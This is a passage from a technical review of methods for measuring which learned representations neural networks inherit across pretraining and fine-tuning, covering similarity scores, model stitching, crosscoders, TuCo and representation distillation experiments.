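The opposite failure, in which a score misses a change that matters, is more serious for measuring inheritance. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tested scores by how well they tracked differences in what a probe could extract from a representation. According to Davari and colleagues' summary of one result, CKA barely changes when an experimenter removes low-variance directions, even if a probe then does much worse. Yet a network can need those directions. When Lampinen and colleagues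 cut one network's representation down to its two strongest directions, it still computed the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four directions.

Other scores do not clearly solve the problem. One of them, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, measures how far apart two representations remain after one is rotated to match the other as closely as possible. Ding and colleagues found that on language tasks, this distance and CKA tracked probe accuracy better than PWCCA did. But Klabunde and colleagues report that in a later benchmark of more than 20 measures, none was consistently best at predicting differences in accuracy and output.

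### Stitching one network into another

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The experimenter freezes the lower layers of one network and the upper layers of another, then connects them with a small trainable layer. Experimenters normally restrict this stitching layer to multiplying, adding and shifting, so that it can translate between the networks without doing much computation itself. The score is the combined network's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the network that supplied the upper layers.

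Stitching can avoid one problem with resetting layers. In the two-weight network, a reset doubled the output only because the other weight had adjusted. A stitching layer could restore the output exactly by halving the signal. More generally, using a stitching layer to connect a network's pretrained lower layers to its fine-tuned upper layers would distinguish a simple mismatch from a real difference in what the lower layers represent.

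Researchers commonly train the stitching layer in one of two ways. Task-loss matching adjusts it until the combined network gives the right answers. Direct matching adjusts it until its output is as close as possible to the representation the upper layers normally receive. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared both methods with other similarity scores on ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They first checked whether each score rated a layer as most similar to itself, then whether the score matched corresponding layers in two networks trained from different random weights. The table gives the percentage of layers each method identified correctly.

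| Method | Same layer, ResNet | Same layer, transformer | Matching layer, ResNet | Matching layer, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 100 | 100 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |
| Task-loss matching | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |

Task-loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to the stitching layer producing activity that the upper layers never normally receive but that happens to trigger the right answers. Direct matching avoids this problem because it doesn't use the answers. CKA was the best at matching layers between networks, but in the transformers it identified the right layer only about a third of the time. PWCCA did no better there than guessing among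 12 layers. Some of these errors may not be faults in the scores, because corresponding layers in separately trained transformers may really be less distinct.

A stitched network can also work when the two networks represent very different things. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched models trained on entirely different tasks and types of data into image classifiers. Even random noise worked if it formed clusters, probably because the stitching layer only has to map each cluster to a region that the upper layers already assign to the right class. If so, good accuracy shows that the lower layers separate the classes, but not that they use the features the upper layers learned to use.

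### What each network ignores

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test based on which inputs a network represents the same way. For each training image, they start with random noise and adjust it until the lower network's representation of it almost exactly matches that of the image, though the two may look nothing alike to a person. They train the stitching layer on these adjusted inputs to reproduce what the upper network would normally compute from each one, then test it on ordinary images. If the upper network uses details that the lower one discards, it responds differently to the adjusted inputs than to the original images, and the stitching layer learns the wrong mapping.

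They tried this with a lower network that had learned to classify images by a coloured pixel that revealed the class. Under ordinary stitching, it was highly compatible with a normal classifier in the deep layers, but under the stricter test, agreement quickly fell to chance. Agreement fell least sharply for networks that differed only in their random start, more sharply for those trained by a different method, and most sharply for the network trained with coloured pixels.

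In another experiment, the coloured pixels appeared only in the images used to train and test the stitched network, so neither original network had seen them during its own training. Ordinary stitching still exploited them, so its score can reflect information that passes through the lower layers even though they never learned it. The stricter test greatly reduced this effect. It works only when the upper network supplies the training targets, because correct labels stay the same however that network responds to the altered inputs.

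Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no independent measure of similarity exists to check their test against, and that they studied only image classifiers. The test may also be too strict for measuring inheritance. If a fine-tuned network kept every old feature and started using one more detail of the image, the altered inputs would reveal a difference even though the network had lost nothing.

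### Why both directions matter

Inheritance is directional because it concerns how much of the old representation can still be recovered from the new one. CKA gives the same number whichever network comes first, so it cannot distinguish losing a feature from gaining one. Suppose the old representation has features with variances 9 and 1, and fine-tuning adds a third with variance 9. CKA is about 0.71. It would also be about 0.71 if the old representation had all three features and fine-tuning removed one with variance 9. Linear regression can distinguish these cases, since predicting the old representation from the new one explains all the variance in the first case and 53% in the second.

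*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) builds a general account around this asymmetry. It defines the usable information in a representation as how much the representation reduces the prediction error of a specified kind of predictor. If the predictor has to be linear, information that only a nonlinear calculation could extract does not count. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither contains usable information about the answer that the other lacks. Stitching estimates this gap, but one stitched network tests only one direction.

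A network computes each layer from the one below it, so the lower layer always contains enough information to produce the higher one. Converting back may be impossible because the higher layer may have discarded some of that information. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models and found that stitching often worked much better in one direction than the other. They suggest using the smaller of the two scores.

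Reporting the scores from both stitching directions is more informative about inheritance than reporting only the lower one. Stitching the fine-tuned lower layers into the pretrained upper layers and testing on the old task shows whether the old information is still usable. Stitching the pretrained lower layers into the fine-tuned upper layers shows whether the new task needs anything the old representation lacked. A network that had added features without losing any could do well on the first test and badly on the second, and the lower score alone would make it look as if the network had forgotten old features.

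Functional similarity also depends on the task used to measure it. Almudévar and Ortega tested a dataset with 100 classes grouped into 20 broader ones and found, almost without exception, that similarity was at least as high on the broad classes as on the fine ones. An easy test can therefore hide the loss of detailed features. They also prove that if each representation can be reconstructed perfectly from the other, the two are functionally similar for every task that depends only on the input. This is consistent with the failures of CKA, because a score of 0.99 does not mean perfect reconstruction, and some task may depend entirely on the missing part. Their experiments included no transformers, so it is unclear how well the account applies to language models.

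### Choosing a baseline

The easiest baseline is to shuffle the rows of one table, which pairs each input's activity in one representation with a different input's activity in the other. In a model that controls robots, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found a CKA of 0.79 between two layers, compared with 0.02 after shuffling. The high score therefore didn't arise from chance alone, but the similarity could still come from the inputs, because shuffling destroys that kind of similarity too.

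Comparing two untrained networks shows how much similarity the inputs and the architecture produce without any learning. The most useful baseline for inheritance is a network trained on the new task from scratch, because it has learned the same task without the old representation. Suppose an early layer has a CKA of 0.92 with the pretrained network after fine-tuning, and the same layer of the scratch network has 0.88. In a late layer, the scores are 0.45 and 0.15. The late layer has much stronger evidence of inheritance despite its lower score, because it exceeds the baseline by 0.30, while the early layer exceeds it by only 0.04. The same baseline works for stitching. However, this baseline may lead to underestimates of inheritance, because a fine-tuned network can inherit a feature that it would otherwise have learned.

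*Unveiling the Dynamics of Transfer Learning Representations* likewise argues against interpreting raw scores or comparing them across layers. It proposes fine-tuning on increasingly randomized versions of the new dataset to measure how much a representation changes when there is less real structure to learn. On data without a meaningful hierarchy, smaller networks tended to unlearn what they had learned in pretraining, while larger ones kept using it.

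Repeating the measurement with other inputs and training runs helps rule out chance results. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) found that a language model's third-to-last layer changed the most. The pattern across layers was almost identical with paraphrased prompts and across three fine-tuning runs (correlations of 0.99). The paper still calls the result correlational because repeating a measurement can't show that the change in that layer caused the change in behaviour.

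With these baselines, a similarity score can support the claim that a layer's arrangement of inputs is closer to the old one than training on the new task alone would have made it. No baseline corrects for the extra weight CKA gives to strong features, so the score cannot rule out the loss of a weak feature that later learning depended on. Detecting that loss requires comparing the two networks feature by feature.

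## Which individual features survive fine-tuning, and which are new?

Comparing two networks feature by feature requires a list of their features. A layer can encode many more features than it has units, as long as only a few are active at once, so its units can't serve as that list. Researchers instead train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to learn a long list of directions, called a sparse dictionary, and to approximate each activity pattern as a weighted sum of a few of them. The activity on the word "women" might be close to three times one direction plus twice another. A researcher who reads the texts that activate each direction most might find that one responds to plural nouns and the other to words for people. Dictionaries fitted separately to two models are hard to compare, because each fit can divide up the activity differently.

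### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a single dictionary fitted to both models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, explain how it works. The experimenter runs the same text x through the original (base) model and the fine-tuned one and records the same layer's activity in each. An encoder reads both recordings and gives each feature j a single activation fⱼ(x), which is zero for most features. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's recording:

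base activity ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) · dⱼ(base) + constant

fine-tuned activity ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) · dⱼ(tuned) + constant

Each feature has the same activation in both lines but a separate direction d for each model. Training reduces the error in both reconstructions while keeping few features active.

If a feature helps to rebuild only the fine-tuned model's activity, its base direction is useless and should shrink to almost nothing. The relative decoder norm detects this by comparing the lengths of the two directions. Its simplest form is

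R = ‖d(tuned)‖ / (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(tuned)‖).

Here are two invented features:

| Feature | Length in base decoder | Length in fine-tuned decoder | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 / 2.2 = 0.55 |
| Refusing a request | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.05 = 0.95 |

A value near 0.5 suggests a shared feature, and a value near 1 suggests one found only in the fine-tuned model. Minder and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which gives 0.58 and 0.98 for these two features. They classify features with values from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared and those with values of at least 0.9 as specific to the fine-tuned model.

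### Features that only seemed new

Minder and colleagues used a dictionary of 73,728 entries to compare the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with that of its chat version. With the standard crosscoder, 3,176 entries counted as chat-only, but 2,132 of these (67%) were also present in the base model.

Some features are falsely identified as new because of the penalty that keeps activations sparse. For each active feature, the standard method adds a penalty equal to its activation times the sum of its two decoder lengths. If a feature contributes only a little to the base model's activity, removing its base direction can reduce the penalty more than it increases the error. The base decoder length then goes to zero even though the base model has the feature. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

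The penalty also allows latent decoupling, in which one shared feature splits into a base-only entry and a chat-only entry. A shared feature with activation 1 and length 1 in both decoders has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two separate entries with the same direction have a total penalty of 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared version. The Gemma dictionary contained 109 pairs of supposedly model-specific entries that pointed in nearly the same direction.

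One test for false entries takes an entry's direction in the chat decoder and finds the multiple of it that best explains the base model's activity. It does the same for the chat model, then divides the base multiple by the chat multiple. A ratio near 0 means that the base model lacks the feature, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. If a feature always had the same strength when it was on, a ratio of 0.8 would mean that the base model contains it for 80% of the inputs where the chat model does.

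To fix this, they replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text, about 100 per position on average. A split feature now takes up two of these places instead of the one that a shared feature needs. The table shows how many features counted as new under each method, with the number of false ones in brackets.

| Fine-tuned model | Standard crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
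|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 (2,132) | 134 (1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 (1,210) | 97 (13) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 (1,071) | 17 (2) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical texts | 246 (235) | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 (58) | 0 |

The number of features counted as chat-specific depends heavily on the cut-off ratio, which sets how much of a trace in the base model is allowed. In the BatchTopK dictionary for Gemma, 301 entries had ratios below 0.2 and 2,035 had ratios below 0.6.

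The zeros in the last two rows are also weaker evidence than they seem. Medical training may have added features that this dictionary had no room for, because the method favours shared features. A feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model (1.2 in total) takes priority over one that reduces it by 1.0 in only one model. When Minder and colleagues removed this preference, they found more chat-only entries, but more of them were split features.

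Many of Gemma's 134 chat-only features have clear meanings, such as refusing a harmful request or detecting a false statement by the user. About 40% fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the chat model relies on such features. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK entries with the highest relative norms, added features from this set to the base model's activity, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. Over the first few words of a response, the top half of the set closed 50% of the gap between predictions made from the base model's activity alone and the chat model's own, and the bottom half closed 6%. The relative norm therefore picks out features that matter to the chat model. But the dictionary is incomplete. Over whole responses, all its features together closed 59% of the gap, and the activity it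 failed to capture accounted for at least as much.

A more basic problem for measuring inheritance is that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that now fires in new contexts. In about 60% of the 109 split pairs, both models had the direction, but it fired mainly in different contexts in each. An old direction that fires in new contexts is at least partly inherited, but it would be counted as new.

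### Looking for small changes

The preference for shared features is a particular problem after narrow fine-tuning, such as teaching a model one false fact, because the change in the layer's activity may be rare and small but have a large effect on behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a term to the training objective that rewards the dictionary for predicting the difference between the two models' activity. It reserves 20% of the entries for shared features and excludes them from the new term so that they cannot absorb the difference. It also has both models answer the same prompts, then records each model reading both sets of answers, which draws out differences caused by fine-tuning.

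The Delta-Crosscoder paper tested its method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, some trained on false facts and others trained to hide a secret word. Adding or subtracting the directions of the three features with the highest relative norms in each model reliably changed the trained behaviour, while features from earlier crosscoders had no comparable effect. Delta-Crosscoder is useful for finding what changed, but it can't estimate how much of a model is new, because its design reserves four fifths of the dictionary for differences.

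Success on narrowly fine-tuned models may not carry over to models trained more broadly. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that narrow fine-tuning leaves a trace in a model's activations even when the model reads unrelated text. The researchers averaged the change in activations over the first few words of random web pages. When they added this average back to the fine-tuned model, it wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of this effect, so the trace seems to be a form of overfitting that makes these models unusually easy to analyse.

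### Following features through pretraining

Crosscoders can also compare checkpoints from a single training run. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) fitted them to pairs and triples of pretraining checkpoints from three language models with about a billion weights each. They mainly compared how much each feature mattered for subject-verb agreement. At each checkpoint, they estimated how much setting a feature to zero would change the model's preference for the correct word. To compare the model's reliance on that feature across checkpoints, they divided the size of each effect by the sum of the sizes at all the checkpoints, so effects of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 give scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

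The table shows four features of Pythia-1B after training on 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens (words or word fragments).

| What the feature detects | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Accuracy on the task rose above 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed stable, but the features the model used kept changing. It generally came to rely less on detectors for particular fragments and more on detectors for grammatical classes. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would suggest that the model had relied on the "man" feature throughout, but that feature had almost no effect at the intermediate checkpoint.

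In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features found early in training often responded to one language and later ones to several. Bayazit and colleagues describe this as early features merging into more general ones. Such merging would mean that later learning built on earlier features. But the scores would look much the same if the model had learned the general features separately while the language-specific ones faded.

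The scores also discard the sign of each effect. If a feature harmed performance at one checkpoint and helped equally at another, it would score 0.5 at both and look like a stable feature. (Bayazit and colleagues do follow signed effects for a few of the features.)

### Early activity that is harmful at first

Reversals like this happen. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave Pythia models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Early in training, the models came to prefer the repeated name, "John". At update 2,000, the 160-million-weight model chose correctly between the two names only 32% of the time, but later it was almost always right. Its general prediction error fell throughout this period.

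Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. At the low point, some heads were copying the repeated name towards the output. Replacing what they computed for each prompt with a fixed average improved the models' preference for the correct name. The head that would later suppress the repeated name was almost inactive. It directed under 1% of its attention to the second "John" at the low point, but 85% a thousand updates later.

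Dahiya and Blondin then replaced the whole activity pattern at the second "John". They scored each model by how much it favoured the correct name over the wrong one. The replacement raised this score by 0.95 at the low point and lowered it by 4.12 in the fully trained model, so activity that was harmful early in training had become essential by the end. They showed this reversal for the activity at that position, not for the individual copying heads. The reversal means that an early representation's value can depend on how the rest of the network has learned to use it, and that removing it at a single checkpoint can give a misleading answer.

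In another test, Dahiya and Blondin inserted the mature suppressing head's weights into the early model. This alone closed 35% to 68% of the gap to the final score, depending on model size. The early network must therefore already have contained much of the information that the later head uses. But the head might have developed just as quickly without copying. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may become useful only once copying exists, or that the training data may determine the order in which the two develop. They say that deciding between these explanations would require changing the data or intervening during training.

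### Stable behaviour, changing neurons

Whether a feature has survived also depends on what counts as the same feature. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed 169 elements of Python, such as the "for" loop, through the pretraining of OpenCoder-1.5B. Each element's "carriers" are the 5% of the model's 147,456 neurons that respond most strongly to it relative to the same word used in another role.

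For the 16 elements whose grammar determines what must come next, the model's error stopped improving within the first 4% of training, but its reliance on the carriers continued to grow. At 4% of training, removing the current carriers raised the error by 0.25 nats more than removing random neurons, and by the end the difference was 0.40 nats. The set of carriers kept changing throughout training for all 169 elements. Only 14% of the carriers measured at 4% of training were still carriers at the end, and removing that old set from the final model was not clearly more harmful than removing random neurons.

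By this measure, very little was inherited. Yet a linear probe could identify the elements from the model's activity with a median accuracy of at least 99.8% at all three trained checkpoints tested, so the information was present at each of them. Wilam points out that this does not contradict Bayazit and colleagues, because tracking a set of neurons is different from tracking a learned feature. A crosscoder has a separate decoder for each checkpoint, so a feature can count as persistent if it keeps firing on the same inputs, even if different units carry it.

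The changes were not completely random, since a neuron that had left a set was about three times as likely to return as a comparable neuron outside the set was to join. Wilam's best-supported explanation is that many sets of neurons can perform the same function and training keeps moving among them. The same neurons did not carry more frequent elements for longer, which is some evidence that frequency doesn't fix a representation in particular neurons. These results come from one training run and artificial Python prompts, so it is unclear how well they generalize.

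### New behaviour from old parts

Fine-tuning is usually much shorter than pretraining, which leaves less time for such turnover. Detailed studies often find that fine-tuned models still use the same components as before. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how models keep track of objects in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. Given text stating that the apple is in box F and the computer is in box Q, for example, a model must identify what a given box contains. In Llama-7B, the researchers found a circuit, or group of components that together perform a task, made up of 72 attention heads. It matched the full model's accuracy when all the other heads were disabled. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

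| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random groups of the same number of heads scored almost zero, so the agreement is not due to chance. In Goat-7B, the old heads account for 0.07 of the 0.16 improvement, and the rest requires other heads. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models directly for circuits, they found 175 heads in each, including most of the original 72. Fine-tuning had therefore improved and extended an old mechanism.

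Much of the fine-tuned models' improvement at tracking objects came from better information about the position of the correct object. Copying the activity of circuit components from a fine-tuned model into the original improved the original's performance, so the two models' representations were still compatible. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned models rely on an inherited mechanism, but it doesn't show how they would have learned to track objects without it.

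Jain, Kirk and Lubana (*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, 2023) used artificial tasks, where they could control which abilities a model had before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning rarely changed these abilities. It typically added a thin "wrapper" on top, which made it look as if an ability had changed. Training on a related task revived the hidden ability within a few updates. The revival shows that the fine-tuned model kept the ability, and its speed suggests that relearning depends on what remains. But a wrapper that hides an ability does not necessarily build on it. The ability may have survived only because fine-tuning had little effect on it.

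In other cases, new behaviour uses a feature the base model already had. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They found a direction in the activity of the base model Llama-3.1-8B that caused backtracking when added to the activity of a version fine-tuned for reasoning, but not when added to that of the base model. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed how the rest of the network responds to this direction. Ward and colleagues think the direction is one of several that work together to produce backtracking.

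A crosscoder fitted to that layer might well classify the direction as shared and miss the change in how later layers use it. Crosscoders may therefore classify a feature as shared even though its effects have changed, or as new when only the inputs that activate it have changed.

### Splitting a response into old and new

In *TuCo*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a particular response, rather than counting features. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. At each layer of the fine-tuned model, they feed the current total to both that layer and the same layer of the pretrained model. The pretrained layer's output is the pretraining component, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned layer's output gives the fine-tuning component.

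They then add up each component over all layers at the last position of the prompt and compare the sizes of the two sums:

TuCo = ‖fine-tuning sum‖ / (‖pretraining sum‖ + ‖fine-tuning sum‖).

If the pretraining sum has size 90 and the fine-tuning sum has size 10, TuCo is 0.10. Changes that cancel out across layers do not count toward TuCo.

The fine-tuning component affects behaviour. Multiplying it by 1.25 throughout Llama 2 13B raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. TuCo was generally higher on chats than on web text, as expected of models fine-tuned on chats, and it separated the two well in eight of nine models. TuCo was lower on prompts designed to get around safety training, and usually lower still when the prompts succeeded.

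However, a high TuCo doesn't mean that old features were unimportant. In the two-weight network, all of the new output passed through a pretrained feature that was initially unconnected to it. Splitting the last layer's output as TuCo does would attribute all of it to fine-tuning, because the pretrained version of that layer contributes nothing. A low TuCo doesn't show that old features matter to the new task either, since the pretrained layers may be computing something unrelated to it. TuCo measures how much the layers' computation has changed, not inheritance or reliance.

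### From inherited to needed

These studies do not establish that later learning needed the features it inherited. When most of a network's features are inherited, almost any new behaviour will use some of them. In the BatchTopK dictionary for Gemma, 62,373 of the 73,728 entries (85%) counted as shared and only 0.2% as chat-only. Finding an inherited feature in a new behaviour is therefore unremarkable unless the behaviour relies on it more than on other inherited features that are equally strong and equally often active.

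Even if the network relied heavily on a feature, that would not show how well it could have learned without it. In the earlier example with two hidden units, the old unit supplied nearly all of the new output, but the blank unit could have learned to produce that output alone, only more slowly. The trained network would have looked almost the same if the blank unit had been a thousand times slower or unable to learn at all. Inspecting the finished network therefore can't distinguish these cases, no matter how detailed the resulting list of features is.

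Such a list can still improve the experiment that would distinguish them, by identifying which features to remove before fine-tuning and which similar features to remove as controls. If removing the first group slows learning of the new behaviour much more than removing the controls does, the speed of that learning depended on the first group.

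## Can an earlier representation be shown to cause later learning?

An experimenter can estimate how much later learning depends on an earlier representation by changing the representation and running the later learning again. The experimenter can change it directly, for example by replacing what a layer computes, or indirectly, by changing the data that produced it. Either way, the estimate is reliable only if the change affected little else.

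### Same pretraining, different fine-tuning

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 copies of a six-layer transformer for the same amount of training. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The data described a simplified world of 5,175 cities. Each statement gave the result of one of seven geometric calculations, such as the distance between two cities, and identified the cities only by arbitrary codes. The training text never gave these cities' coordinates, so a model could learn the map only from these results.

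Yang and Park fine-tuned models on a new task, calculating the signed angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The test mixed the two groups, and answers within 10 degrees counted as correct. Guessing scores 0.06, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10. Yang and Park count only scores above 0.205 as generalization, because models never trained on data relating the two groups could reach 0.20.

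The final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but test scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 62 of the 278 models passed 0.205, and 15 reached 0.30. Lower pretraining loss was only weakly associated with better scores (correlation −0.41). Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, two were among the 15 with the best scores, about as many as expected by chance.

Small differences in loss do not explain the spread. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the models from the checkpoint where each first reached the same loss, and the scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. Chance during fine-tuning doesn't explain most of it either. When they fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variation. They then paired the starting weights from each of ten runs with the data order from every one of the ten. A run's original score didn't predict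 the scores of new runs that shared only its starting weights or only its data order. So data order matters only in combination with the starting weights.

A test on the same kind of examples as the fine-tuning data would show almost none of this variation. On those examples, the median model was right 89% of the time, and models that failed on mixed groups did as well as those that succeeded. Differences between the pretrained models affected how the new learning generalized much more than whether it happened.

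### Supplying the correct map

These results show that something about pretraining affects later learning, but it may not be the representation. To test whether the representation is the cause, Yang and Park gave the model the correct map directly (oracle injection). They used a learned linear transformation to turn each city's true coordinates into a vector, then added this vector to the model's activity at the end of the city's code, in every layer after the first. The average score rose from 0.17 to 0.90.

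The control shuffled the coordinates among the cities, so that each city had a consistent but wrong location. The control models still learned the fine-tuning examples (87% correct on new examples of the same kind), but their score on mixed groups stayed at 0.17. The gain therefore came from the correct geometry, not just from having a distinct marker for each city. All three conditions used a somewhat different training recipe from the main experiment, so their scores are comparable only with one another.

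When Yang and Park removed the coordinates at test time, performance fell to chance or below, so the finished models relied on them. But Yang and Park supplied the injected map during fine-tuning as well as pretraining, so new learning could not erase it as it can an ordinary pretrained representation. The experiment therefore shows how well a model can learn with a correct map that is always available, which pretraining does not normally provide.

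### Copying a representation into another model

A more realistic test is to give a poor model the representation of a good one. Yang and Park did this by representation distillation, in which one model (the recipient) trains to reproduce the internal activity of another (the teacher). The recipient first trained on ordinary pretraining text with the loss

L = ‖h(x) − h_teacher(x)‖²,

where h(x) is the activity after the fifth layer for text x. It then learned the angle task with this loss still in force. For comparison, they ran behaviour distillation, in which the recipient learns to match the teacher's predictions on the same text instead of its activity.

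The table gives the scores of two poor models on mixed groups. Most entries are single runs.

| Treatment | Recipient A | Recipient B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Behaviour distillation, then fine-tuning | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| No copying, but a penalty on changing the representation during fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Representation copied, then ordinary fine-tuning | 0.20, falling to 0.13 | 0.10 |
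| Representation copied, then a penalty on moving away from the recipient's own recent state | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Representation copied, with the pull towards the teacher kept on | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Copying the representation helped, unlike copying the behaviour. Behaviour distillation increased how often the recipients' top prediction matched the teacher's from 81% to only 83–84%, so the recipients still did not behave exactly like the teacher. Making the distillation term in the loss five times stronger brought the scores to just 0.11 and 0.10.

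The table also shows a weakness in the causal argument. When copying was followed by ordinary fine-tuning, neither recipient exceeded 0.205. Clear gains appeared only when the pull towards the teacher continued during the new learning, so the intervention changed the later phase as well as the earlier representation. The gains did not come simply from copying the teacher's answers, because the teacher had not learned the angle task and every pretrained model was at chance on it. But the result supports only the narrower claim that a good representation helps if something keeps it in place.

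The effect was fairly general. With another teacher, the scores of seven of eight recipients rose from 0.07–0.15 to 0.27–0.35. Yang and Park also copied each of 274 models into the same recipient. The recipient's score correlated at 0.70 with the teacher's own score when the teacher learned the task under a penalty for changing its representation. In a smaller comparison of 29 teachers, the teachers' scores after ordinary fine-tuning did not predict the gains (correlation −0.21). Yang and Park explain that an ordinary score also reflects how much fine-tuning reshapes the representation. Even the best recipients scored far below the 0.90 that models reached with injected coordinates.

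Reshaping also helps explain why poor models learned the fine-tuning examples so well. With the penalty in place, accuracy on examples of the fine-tuned kind ranged from 0.10 to 0.86 instead of clustering near 0.89, and the models that did badly were mostly the ones that generalized badly. A model can apparently fit the examples by distorting its map, and has to do this more when the map is poor. In ordinary fine-tuning, models whose weights changed less also tended to generalize better, though the correlation was modest (−0.40).

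### Groups that pretraining kept apart

Yang and Park also changed the pretraining data by removing every statement that related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. Models trained on this data learned a separate map for each group. None of the 30 fine-tuning runs scored above 0.20 on mixed groups.

They then trained such models on the missing statements before teaching the angle task. This made the two maps less distinct but did not join them, and none of the 25 runs scored above 0.205. Representation distillation from a teacher trained on both groups together raised the score to 0.32, even though the fine-tuning examples still never mixed the groups.

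This is good evidence that later training did not easily make up for what earlier training left out. However, the models seem to have been trained on the missing statements for much less time than pretraining lasted, so the failure could reflect too little data as well as data that came too late. There is also no proof that longer training would fail.

### The same test in language models

Yang and Park could repeat the distillation experiment on language models because Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M are each available in ten versions with different pretraining seeds. They invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries. The fine-tuning text stated which city each person lived in and which country each city was in. It also included questions about which country 240 of the people lived in. They tested the models with the same question about the other 160 people, whose country a model could work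 out only by combining two facts. Chance accuracy is 0.05, and before fine-tuning none of the models could answer any of the questions.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the worst 160M model scored 0.222. Pulling the representation at its tenth layer (of 12) towards a strong model's raised the score to 0.403. A control pulled the same layer towards the model's own pretrained state, to test whether any penalty on changing the representation might help, and scored 0.256. Most of the gain came from using the strong model's representation. At the second layer, pulling towards the strong model's representation worked no better than the control.

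In the 410M models, two weak recipients rose from 0.278 and 0.370 to roughly 0.47–0.56 when distillation acted on layer 20 or 22 of 24. In 22 of the 24 combinations of layer, strength, teacher and recipient, every treated run beat every control run. But the method is sensitive to its settings. An earlier attempt with much stronger distillation at layers 8 and 12 did no better than the control and sometimes did worse (0.28 against 0.40 in one case). Behaviour distillation again had little effect. This time the test was stronger, because the recipient came to agree with the teacher on 92–96% of next words or word fragments.

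One of the two 410M teachers scored only 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning, lower than the recipients it helped. Its representation was useful, but ordinary fine-tuning did not make good use of it. As in the city experiments, the pull continued throughout fine-tuning, so the gain combines the effects of having a better representation and of protecting it.

### Holding part of a circuit in its working state

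Clamping is more precise than distillation, which changes everything a layer represents. The experimenter fixes one part of a circuit in its finished, working state from the start of training, then watches how the rest forms. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) developed the method in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* to study a circuit that completes repeated patterns.

Given the sequence A 0 B 1 A, an induction circuit predicts 0, because 0 followed the earlier A. The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. In the first layer, a previous-token head adds to each position a record of the item just before it, so the position of 0 also carries a record of A. In the second layer, the induction head attends from the final A to the position with the matching record, which holds 0, and copies that 0 to the output.

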